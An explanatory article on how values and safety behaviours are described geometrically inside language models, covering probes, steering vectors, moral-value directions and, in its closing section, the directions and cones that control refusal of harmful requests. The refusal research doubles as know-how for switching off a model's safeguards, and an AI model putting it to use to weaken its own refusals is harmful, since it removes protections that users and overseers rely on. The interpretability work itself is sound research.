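# Geometric descriptions of values and safety in neural networks, and their limits

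## What it means to describe a value geometrically

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, converts text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so researchers can ask where the points for honest and dishonest statements lie and what separates them. A geometric description of a value is an answer to this kind of question, such as a direction along which honesty increases, a boundary between safe and unsafe requests, or a region that contains acceptable behaviour. Refusal of harmful requests is the best-known case, and researchers have made similar claims about truthfulness and political leaning.

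The geometric approach rests on a view of neural networks that Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, traces to 1987 work by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. They held that a network stores information in the joint pattern of many neurons, not in one neuron per concept. So researchers study the whole list of numbers that describes the pattern. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the list for "king" minus the list for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a fixed step through the space. The approach later drew interest for safety, and Bau quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic who hope that a full inventory of what a network represents would give confidence that it will never deliberately deceive.

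In this work, "value" can mean something a model represents or something it acts on. A model represents honesty if its internal numbers differ between honest and dishonest text, and it acts on honesty if honesty shapes what it writes. It could represent honesty well enough to recognise every lie and still write lies itself.

### From text to points

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes how a language model generates text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. "Cat" might become 1777. The model uses a table learned in training to convert that number into a long list of numbers, such as [0.41, …, 0.97]. Each layer of the model then alters the list in turn, partly through attention, which brings in information from other tokens. After the last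 layer, the model turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, such as "sleeps", adds it to the text and starts again.

The layers matter because a word's meaning depends heavily on the words around it. In one of Braun's examples, the reply "Not too bad actually", the table entry for "bad" is the same as it would be in a complaint, and only the later layers can represent that the speaker is doing fine.

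An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one position in the text. If the list has $d$ entries, the activation is a point in a $d$-dimensional representation space, or equivalently the arrow (vector) from the origin to that point. In current models $d$ often exceeds 1,000. Each layer has its own representation space, and the model computes an activation at every layer for every position in a prompt, so any geometric claim depends on which layer and position are chosen.

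A direction is a vector $u$ of length 1. The projection of an activation $h$ onto $u$ is

$$h \cdot u = h_1u_1 + h_2u_2 + \dots + h_du_d$$

and it measures how far $h$ reaches along $u$, like the shadow that the arrow casts on a line. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the length of $h$. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the two arrows, so doubling $h$ doubles the projection and leaves the cosine alone. All the points that share one projection $t$ form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat sheet in three. A hyperplane cuts the space into two half-spaces.

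### A worked example

Suppose a model had only two numbers per activation and a researcher wanted to find a direction for considerateness. She runs three sentences about considerate acts through the model and records the activations (3, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 6). Three sentences about inconsiderate acts give (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference of means, (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction $u$ = (0.6, 0.8).

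The considerate sentences have projections of 5.8, 5.6 and 7.8 on $u$, and the others have 0.8, 2.2 and 1.2. The midpoint of the group averages, 6.4 and 1.4, is 3.9, so she sets the boundary at 0.6$x$ + 0.8$y$ = 3.9. A seventh sentence has the activation (4, 1). Its projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, which is below 3.9, so she classifies it as inconsiderate. Its cosine with $u$ is about 0.78. The point (8, 2) has the same cosine but a projection of 6.4, so it falls on the considerate side of the boundary.

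To steer the model, she adds a multiple of $u$ to the activation while the model runs, and the later layers compute from the altered point. Adding 2$u$ moves (4, 1) to (5.2, 2.6), with a projection of 5.2, well inside the considerate half-space. Adding the whole difference of means moves it to (7, 5), with a projection of 8.2, higher than that of any sentence she started from. The arithmetic guarantees only that the point has moved, so she has to test whether the model's next words become more considerate.

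Her threshold rule is a simple probe. More often, an algorithm adjusts a probe's weights and threshold to sort as many labelled examples correctly as possible, and the resulting weights need not point along the difference of means. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate why with the properties "cat" and "happy". If the vectors for these properties overlap, a probe along the "cat" vector would also respond to happiness. A probe that responds to "cat" but not to "happy" has to be at right angles to the "happy" vector, so it points in a different direction from the "cat" vector.

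Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a difference of means and a set of probe weights are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If the first coordinate of every activation in the example is multiplied by 10, the difference of means becomes (30, 4), and the weights that give each sentence its old score become (0.06, 0.8). The two arrows pointed the same way before the change and now have a cosine of about 0.21, although every sentence keeps its classification. A reported cosine between two value directions therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates. This problem arises in practice inside the attention mechanism, where one set of vectors can be stretched and another shrunk to match without changing any output of the model. That rescaling does not affect the activations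 that pass between layers, where most steering takes place.

### Directions, boundaries and regions

Suppose another sentence has the activation (12, 15) and a projection of 19.2. If considerateness is a direction, this sentence is far more considerate than any of the others and, read literally, three times as considerate as the average considerate sentence. If there is only a boundary between considerate and inconsiderate sentences, it counts as considerate, but the boundary doesn't measure how considerate it is. If the considerate cases form a region around (4, 5), such as a disc of radius 2 that contains all three considerate examples, the new sentence falls outside it.

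Describing a property as a direction assumes that the property means the same thing everywhere and that it can be more or less present. Braun treats these as separate conditions. One vector has to work across contexts and even languages, and the strength of the property has to vary steadily with the projection onto that vector. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the second condition as a monotonic relation between strength and projection. Positive sentiment plausibly varies by degree in this way, but days of the week do not. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list studies that found the days arranged in a circle, where no direction runs from less to more of a given day. For values, the first condition is probably harder to meet. If a step along a direction $u$ makes a bedside conversation kinder, the same step should also make a contract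 negotiation or a comic sketch kinder.

A boundary assumes less, only that a threshold sorts the cases, and it needs no scale on either side. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the related point that two classes can be separable without any consistent direction that would move an example from one to the other. But a flat boundary also assumes that a sentence can make up for weakness on one coordinate with strength on the other, as (8, 2) does in the example, because the score behind the boundary is a weighted sum. If the coordinates stood for honesty and tact, a sentence with enough tact would pass however dishonest it was.

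Describing a value as a region assumes that cases close to clear examples of considerate conduct are also considerate. Researchers often take the region to be convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines such a shape for a class of inputs, consisting of all the weighted averages of their activations. Convexity implies that a blend of two acceptable cases is acceptable. Which cases count as close depends on how distance is measured. The seventh sentence, at (4, 1), is 3 units from the inconsiderate average and 4 from the considerate one. After the tenfold stretch, it is 30 units from the inconsiderate average and still 4 from the considerate one. The stretch can therefore change a verdict based on the nearest typical case, whereas a boundary still separates the same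 cases once its weights are adjusted.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on values inside networks starts from directions. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes two forms of this hypothesis. In the weak form, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, where "feature" is the field's loose term for any property that activations encode. In the strong form, all or the vast majority of features are directions. Smith accepts the weak form but doubts the strong one.

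Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, up from 16 by the end of 2023. Most rely on the weak form, which no counterexample can refute because it claims only that some concepts have directions. The weak form also doesn't help much with any particular value, since finding a direction for sentiment doesn't show whether fairness has one. Lee and colleagues want researchers to limit each claim to one feature and to name the model, the location in the model, and the set of examples it covers.

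How well a linear probe works can depend on how the feature is defined. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white were 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" to the player about to move were 99% accurate. The network represented the board linearly, but not in the terms people would try first, and the same could be true of harmfulness.

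Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for directions without labelled examples. An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct the activations of the model being studied. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of strengths $f_i$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder approximates $h$ as the sum of $f_i d_i$, where each $d_i$ is a direction from a learned dictionary. Training penalises reconstruction errors and keeps the number of active entries low. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on a given input, is called a latent. The dictionary can hold far more directions than the space has dimensions because only a few are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that under this condition the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its dimensions, even if every feature must be readable with a linear probe. In a well-known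 example, researchers at Anthropic found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up pushed the model's writing towards the bridge.

### What counts as evidence

There can be three kinds of evidence for a value direction, none of which guarantees the others. A probe may decode the property from the activations, changing the vector may change the model's behaviour, or the model may use the vector in its normal computation.

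Decoding is the cheapest to show, and it can be far too cheap. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which a hyperplane can divide a set of points into two classes. Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions, in general position, which means that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are $2^p$ ways to give each point one of two labels. A hyperplane through the origin can separate

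$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

of them. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Add one point to the $p$ already there. Every labelling that a hyperplane could separate before remains separable with at least one label on the new point. It remains so with either label if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on whichever side one likes. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(p,N-1)$ such labellings. Hence $C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$, and repeating the step gives the formula.

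When $p$ is no larger than $N$, the sum includes every coefficient and equals $2^{p-1}$, so $C(p,N) = 2^p$ and every labelling is linearly separable, even a meaningless one. An adjustable threshold acts as one extra dimension, so a line in a plane can split three points in every way, and four points in 14 of 16 ways. With 4,000 dimensions, a researcher could label 1,000 moral dilemmas by tossing a coin and still find a hyperplane that sorts them perfectly. Beyond 4,000 examples, separability is no longer guaranteed, but random labels on 7,600 points are still almost certainly separable. The probability falls to one half at 8,000 points and is close to zero at 8,400.

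Perfect accuracy on a probe's training examples can therefore be meaningless. Cover also showed that when there are no more examples than dimensions, fitting a hyperplane to them implies nothing about the class of a new point, because some hyperplanes that fit the examples put the point in one class and others put it in the other. He assumed random labels and set aside the tendency of real examples to cluster by category. This clustering can let a probe classify new examples correctly, and researchers test for it by measuring accuracy on held-out examples, which were not used in training.

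Testing a probe on held-out examples is not enough if they resemble the training set too closely. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a 2019 check in which researchers give each word a random label. A probe can score well by memorising the labels, because the same words appear in the test. Similarly, if every considerate sentence in a collection mentions a gift, including the held-out ones, a probe that only detects gifts can get a perfect score. Only examples written separately, with different wording and a different format, would reveal the mistake. Lee and colleagues cite an early result on word vectors, in which GloVe scored 75% on one set of "king" and "queen" type analogies but under 30% on a larger set.

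Steering provides the second kind of evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a test of causality for probes, because a consistent change in behaviour suggests that the representation influences that behaviour. Accurate decoding does not guarantee successful steering. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that detect a concept when researchers measure along them but suppress it when researchers add them to the model's activations.

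Successfully steering a model along a direction also does not show that the model normally uses that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) gives an example of a toy network with three internal units. The first carries the property, but nothing later depends on it. The second feeds the output but is inactive on ordinary inputs. The third is the one the network normally uses to produce its output. An intervention along the diagonal between the first two changes the output just as a change to the third would, but by a route the network never uses on its own. Something similar can happen in practice. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a steering vector produced the intended next state on 64.3% of held-out examples without writing directly to the internal state that earlier tests had identified. The steering push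 was 2.19 times as large as a direct edit of that state.

To show that a network uses the vector, a researcher has to alter it on ordinary inputs and find that behaviour changes as the property predicts. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) ran such tests on very small models trained on nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the one opened last. In harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but erasing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. The models may still have used the depth information, since further tests suggested that it helps to form the link between partners.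 *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse mismatch in an image model, where some activations influenced the model's count of objects although probes could barely decode the count from them.

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the probe may rely mostly on features that have little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the autoencoder's latents in two ways, by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's own True or False answer was to them. Only two latents appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing latents shared by both rankings flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, while removing latents that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped it on about 6%. The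 study was small and covered one model on one task.

Moral content that a probe can decode from a model's activations may have no effect on the model's judgments. Konrad and colleagues, cited in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), found that a linear probe can decode moral framing from the activations of a pretrained model. The framing lies nearly at right angles to the direction that carries the model's judgments, and it has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

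## Values as directions: tests against theories from psychology

Finding a direction for one value doesn't show how a model represents the relations between values. Three studies from 2026 test whether those relations match theories from psychology. If care and fairness go together in human moral thinking, their directions in a model might be close together, and if people who prize power tend to neglect equality, those two directions might point away from each other. One study reports moral representations that agree with human judgments, and another finds no sign of a grouping that moral psychology predicts. The two studies' measurements differ less than these seemingly opposed conclusions suggest.

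### Two theories of how values relate

Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt, Graham and colleagues developed, holds that human moral judgment draws on a handful of innate concerns, called foundations. The usual list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. In the theory, care, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they tie people into groups.

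Psychologists don't agree on how well the grouping holds. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) cites cross-cultural surveys that support it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Atari and colleagues, who found that the relations between foundations vary a good deal across societies. A model without the two groups could therefore be unlike people in general, or quite like people in some societies.

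Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, so someone who cares about achievement is likely to care about power too. Values on opposite sides conflict, as self-direction does with conformity. The theory predicts how similar every pair of values should be, which gives researchers much more to test than a division into two groups.

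### Finding the foundations in ordinary text

Yu and colleagues studied seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A base model is trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model is trained further to answer requests as an assistant. The researchers started with one-sentence scenes that psychologists use to test the foundations, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. They used a language model to help expand the set to about 200 scenes per foundation and about 200 on social norms, which served as the non-moral contrast. Each foundation's direction is essentially the difference in means between its scenes and the social-norm scenes.

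They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled with a single foundation and measured the posts' projections. This test is demanding because the posts weren't used to build the directions and look nothing like the scenes. On average, labelled posts projected further along the matching direction than non-moral posts, but the two groups overlap heavily. One of the study's measures is the probability that a random labelled post has a higher projection than a random non-moral one, with 50% equivalent to guessing. At the best layer, the median across the base models ranged from 56% for loyalty to 61% for authority. Qwen2.5-7B did best, with an average of 66%. In the last layers of the base Llama-3.1-8B, posts labelled with fairness or sanctity had lower projections on the matching direction than non-moral posts.

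The agreement with human judgments therefore holds for averages, and a moderator who sorted individual posts by their projection on the authority direction would often make mistakes. These figures are also slightly inflated, because Yu and colleagues picked the best layer using the same posts.

Reblitz-Richardson got much higher accuracy, but on a much easier test. The study used three small base models from the OLMo family and pairs of sentences written by a language model. One sentence in each pair involves a foundation, and the other is a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs, or 64 sentences, in a space of 2,048 dimensions. By Cover's counting result, a probe can fit any labels on so few sentences. Every probe reached 100% accuracy at its best layer on the 16 held-out sentences for each foundation, but with so few sentences, the true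 accuracy could be as low as 79%. The held-out sentences also came from the same generator as the training set.

Reblitz-Richardson also checked whether different material leads to the same directions, using 30 of the psychologists' original scenes, five per foundation, and OLMo-2 7B, the largest of the three models. The care directions from the scenes and from the sentence pairs had a cosine of only 0.19. For authority the cosine was 0.07, and the highest was 0.21, for liberty. Random directions in that model's 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016, so the directions from the two sources are more similar than random ones. But an average over five scenes is noisy, and it isn't possible to tell from this comparison whether the model has one care direction or several that depend on the kind of text.

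### How the foundations lie relative to one another

Reblitz-Richardson mainly asked how the six probe directions are arranged. If they nearly coincided, the model would have a single detector for moral content, and if they were all at right angles, it would have six unrelated ones. The directions fell between these extremes, with a mean cosine of 0.23 to 0.27 in layers 6 to 15 of OLMo-2 1B, where they were mostly stable when the training pairs were resampled. Every pair of directions had a positive cosine.

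The method itself could produce this much overlap, because any probe that distinguishes loaded text from neutral text might pick up the same generic difference. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes in the same way for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. These also reached 100% accuracy, but the mean cosine between them was only 0.013. When the non-moral probes all used the same pool of 40 neutral statements as their contrast, instead of matched twins, the mean cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral foundations. This result is more worrying, because the increase came entirely from the choice of contrast set.

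The matched twins avoid that problem, but the comparison with 0.013 is still uneven, because the six foundations all concern morality, whereas tense and topic have no reason to be related. Probes for six different sports might overlap too. The most pressing worry, which Reblitz-Richardson raises, is that moral sentences also tend to be emotional. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control for this, which would use sentences that are emotional but not moral. So the foundations share something that unrelated concepts lack, but it could be emotional charge.

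Reblitz-Richardson compared the average cosine within the two groups that the theory predicts with the average between them, then did the same for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten divisions in all. The p-value is the share of them that do at least as well as the predicted one, so it can't fall below 0.10, and the test could never have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The predicted division never ranked above fourth, and the p-values in this model ran from 0.40 to 0.80. In layer 7, for which the study prints every cosine, pairs from the same group average 0.265 and pairs from different groups average 0.260. A larger study might still find a small effect, but this one gives little reason to expect it.

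Yu and colleagues did not find the two groups either. For each pair of foundations, they built a direction by contrasting one with the other and measured how far it separated the two sets of posts. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups fairness with care. Sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 models. The cosines at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B partly match these results. Loyalty and authority are the closest pair, at 0.33, and fairness has a cosine of 0.29 with authority and 0.26 with care. The results clearly conflict only on sanctity, which fell into the same cluster as care at 10 of OLMo-2 1B's 16 layers.

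So the two studies agree that the predicted grouping is missing. They sound opposed mainly because the human judgments in Yu and colleagues' claim are labels on individual posts, whereas Reblitz-Richardson tested a theory about how the labels relate. The remaining differences have several possible causes:

- **Models.** Yu and colleagues used larger models, half of them instruction-tuned. They suspect that training a model to be fair, helpful and obedient pushes fairness, loyalty and authority together. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, since loyalty and authority are also close in the base models of both studies.
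- **Contrast sets.** Yu and colleagues used one set of social-norm scenes as the contrast for all five foundations. This resembles the arrangement that gave unrelated concepts a mean cosine of 0.53, so some of the overlap between those five directions may have nothing to do with morality. Their direct comparisons between foundations avoid this problem.
- **Sample sizes and methods.** About 200 scenes per foundation should give steadier directions than 32 pairs. The method matters as well. When Reblitz-Richardson replaced probe weights with differences of means on the same sentences, the mean cosine at the first layer rose from 0.22 to 0.41.

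The third study, *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026), did find a slight grouping. It used a revised list of six foundations that splits fairness into equality and proportionality and leaves out liberty. Only care and equality count as individualizing. With difference-of-means directions, the average cosine was about 0.10 higher within groups than between them in both models tested. Six foundations can be divided into a group of two and a group of four in only 15 ways, so the kind of test that Reblitz-Richardson ran could not give this result a p-value below about 0.067.

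### Schwartz's circle

The main experiment by Abootorabi and colleagues uses twenty values on a circle, which give 190 pairs to check and so provide far more data for a statistical test. They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a given value and one that is neutral towards it. Most of the questions come from a collection of arguments that people had labelled with Schwartz's values. For each value, they sampled 200 questions and produced a vector with each of seven steering methods.

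If $b$ and $b'$ are the positions of two values on the circle, numbered from 1 to 20, the predicted similarity of their vectors is

$$T_{bb'} = \cos\big(\min(|b-b'|,\ 20-|b-b'|)\times 18^\circ\big)$$

The minimum gives the shorter way round the circle, and each step is 18° because 20 steps make a full turn. Neighbours should have a cosine of about 0.95, values five steps apart should be at right angles, and values ten steps apart should point in opposite directions. Before measuring the real cosines, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, which removes anything the values have in common, including the kind of shared component that Reblitz-Richardson measured. They then computed the rank correlation between real and predicted similarities, which is 1 if the pairs fall in exactly the predicted order and about 0 if their order is unrelated to the prediction.

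The table gives this correlation and the steering gain for each method. The steering gain is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model picks the answer that expresses the target value.

| Method | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B base | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B instruct | Gain, Qwen base | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B base | Gain, Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
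| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

CAA is a difference of means, and SAS does something similar with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. SphericalSteer and ODESteer also start from the activations of contrasting examples, but SphericalSteer rotates the activation and ODESteer moves it in many small steps. BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer instead fit the vector to make the model prefer the desired answer.

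On the Qwen base model, OPT steers about as well as SAS, yet its vectors have almost no circular structure. This is strong evidence that a vector can promote a value without reflecting how that value relates to others. Steering and circular structure are less clearly separate on Llama, where the three methods that best match the circle also steer more than twice as well as the rest.

A correlation of 0.51 is a moderate fit. The ordinary linear correlation for SAS is also 0.51, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the cosines. The study reports a p-value below $10^{-13}$, which matches a calculation that treats the 190 cosines as independent. They are not independent, because they all come from the same 20 vectors, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. The correlation also seems sensitive to settings. For CAA on Llama-3.1-8B, the study gives 0.50 in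 its comparison of methods and 0.37 in its comparison of model families.

The similarity between vectors for neighbouring values may also come partly from the labels. About 25,500 of the questions came from around 9,300 arguments, so each argument appears under nearly three values on average. If annotators tend to give one argument several neighbouring values, the vectors for those values come partly from the same text and will be similar for that reason alone. When Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a sample that favoured arguments with a single label, the correlations fell, but the gap between the two kinds of method remained. In the Qwen base model, average activations without steering have a correlation of 0.22 with the circle, so some of the structure is present before any steering method sharpens it.

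Larger models matched the circle better. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 as the Qwen3.5 base models grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Instruction tuning lowered the correlation for every method, which the researchers take as a sign that tuning erodes the structure learned in pretraining. That comparison covers a single Qwen model, so the result may not hold for others. In Yu and colleagues' study, tuning usually weakened or barely changed the separation of Reddit posts in the Qwen2.5 models but strengthened it in Llama and Mistral. The two studies measured different things, but both give some reason to expect that tuning affects model families differently.

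### Steering one value and measuring others

Yu and colleagues also steered with their foundation directions. They added each direction to the activation at the end of a questionnaire item, with a push of up to 20% of the activation's usual length, and computed the model's expected rating on a five-point scale. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the care score rose almost exactly in proportion to the push. Fairness and sanctity responded about four-fifths as strongly as care, loyalty about a third as strongly, and authority a sixth as strongly. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning has made obedience and loyalty part of the model's representation of ordinary social norms, so subtracting the social-norm scenes removes much of the signal for authority and loyalty. In four models, steering with a blend of the ten sparse autoencoder latents closest to each direction gave a steeper response in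 17 of 20 cases.

These results need a comparison with random directions to show whether the foundation directions raise the score more steeply. A small push along almost any direction will change a rating roughly in proportion to the size of the push, so the straight line is not surprising. Yu and colleagues also selected the layer at which the score rose most steeply. At any one layer, about half of all random directions would raise the score, and this model has 32 layers to choose from, so a random direction would probably pass the test as well.

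A test on a different questionnaire partly makes up for this. Yu and colleagues pushed each model from authority towards care and gave it questions based on Schwartz's theory. This should raise scores for concern for others and lower scores for tradition and conformity. Of the 84 predictions, six for each model, 64 had the right sign, where a random direction would get about half right. The six scores overlap, since one is an average of two others, so counting models is safer. Ten of the 14 models moved as predicted on at least five scores, and one moved the wrong way on all six. On a question about political ideology, only four models shifted in the expected liberal direction.

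Abootorabi and colleagues tested side effects more systematically. They steered towards each of the 20 values and measured the change in the model's answers on the other 19. They then subtracted the average effect of each steering vector and the average change in each target to isolate the effects specific to each pair of values. With the methods that start from activations, steering towards one value tended to raise its neighbours and lower its opposites. This pattern was nearly absent with BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer. Someone who used one of these three methods to make a model more caring would get the caring answers but have little idea what else had changed.

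The researchers conclude that a vector's fit to the circle predicts these side effects better than its steering gain does. The advantage is modest. Across all methods and both base models, the correlation was higher by 0.06 on one measure of side effects and by 0.18 on the other.

### Random concepts with the same geometry

Structure among directions can also come from high-dimensional geometry rather than from what a model has learned. The clearest demonstration concerns earlier work by Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch on categories such as animals. They studied the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token, after applying a whitening transformation, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. In Gemma-2B, they found that the vector for "animal" was at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal", and that the vectors for sibling categories,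 such as mammals and birds, formed the corners of a polytope.

Critics reran the code with five nonsense categories, each a list of roughly 100 unrelated objects. The right angles and polytopes appeared again, and they also appeared when the critics replaced the trained vectors with random ones. Joy and sadness, which should point in roughly opposite directions, were also at right angles.

The inner product of two random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions is a sum of $n$ terms, each with mean 0 and variance $1/n^2$, so the sum has variance $1/n$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. For Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.022, so the angle between two random vectors is typically within a degree or so of 90°. Whitening also brings real word vectors closer to perpendicular.

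Once the word vectors are at right angles, invented hierarchies behave like real ones. Take any three unit vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ at right angles, declare them a category, and represent it by their average, $m = (a+b+c)/3$. Then $m \cdot a = 1/3$ and $m \cdot m = 1/3$, so

$$m \cdot (a - m) = 0$$

The vector from the category to its member is at right angles to the category's vector for any choice of three words. The polytopes arise just as easily, because in so many dimensions a few random points are almost always all corners, with none lying between the others.

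Of the three studies of values, Reblitz-Richardson's answers this objection best. Its main finding is that the directions for the foundations overlap, whereas random directions in 2,048 dimensions do not. The six non-moral probes show that the procedure alone doesn't create the overlap, and an untrained network doesn't create it either. At the start of OLMo-2 1B's training, the mean cosine was 0.06 and the probes' accuracy was 51%, about chance. After 2,000 training steps, the cosine was 0.31. The objection does apply to another of the study's measurements, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. The six directions always spread over five dimensions, the most the measure allows, but six random directions would too.

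Yu and colleagues include a random baseline for the match between their foundation directions and sparse autoencoder latents, but not for the distances between foundations or the effects of steering. Sorting the same scenes into five arbitrary groups and repeating the analysis would show how much of the closeness of loyalty and authority, or the isolation of sanctity, comes from the method.

Abootorabi and colleagues repeated their analysis with fresh samples and with paraphrased questions, and the main result held, but neither check replaced the values with arbitrary categories. Still, a match with Schwartz's circle is much less likely to arise by chance than right angles or polytopes are, because random vectors would have a correlation of about zero with the circle. Several of the methods they tested also scored about zero. A direct control would shuffle the 20 values around the circle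 many times and recompute the correlation each time, which would also give a p-value that accounts for the dependence between pairs.

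## Refusal and harmfulness: one direction or several

The studies of moral foundations and of Schwartz's circle represented each value as one direction and then compared the directions. Research on refusal examines whether one direction is enough to represent even a single behaviour.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argue that one direction is enough to control refusal. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and computed the direction in each as the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. In every model, changing the activations along this direction changed whether the model refused.

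Finding one direction that controls a behaviour doesn't rule out others that also control it. It was also unclear what this direction represented, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The difference of means therefore mixes the harmfulness of a request with the model's refusal of it.

### A cone of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for vectors by their effect on the model's output instead of averaging activations. They required that adding a larger multiple of a refusal direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that an intervention aimed at refusals of harmful requests not disturb the model's answers to harmless ones.

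They then looked for whole sets of such directions. Take $N$ vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. The cone they generate is

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

and it is a refusal cone if every direction in it meets both conditions. With $b_1$ = (1, 0) and $b_2$ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, so it contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The multipliers can't be negative because the opposite of a vector that promotes refusal should discourage it.

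Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone on 256 sampled directions, and more of the samples worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, against 1,536 in the smallest). A five-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, but it covers only 1/32 of the directions in its five-dimensional subspace, which is a tiny part of the whole activation space.

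The cone also makes cosines harder to interpret, because two perpendicular directions can have the same effect on behaviour. The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ have a cosine of 0, yet both promote refusal, as does every direction between them.

Perpendicular directions act independently at the layer where a researcher intervenes. If $r \cdot v = 0$, then $r \cdot (h + cv) = r \cdot h$, so adding any multiple of $v$ to an activation $h$ leaves its projection on $r$ unchanged. But later layers can mix the two directions. Suppose an activation is (3, 2) and the next layer adds the first number to the second, giving (3, 5). If the researcher lowers the first number to 1 before that layer, the result is (1, 3), so the second number also falls, from 5 to 3. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this in real models when they took a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means. Intervening on either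 direction weakened the other in later layers.

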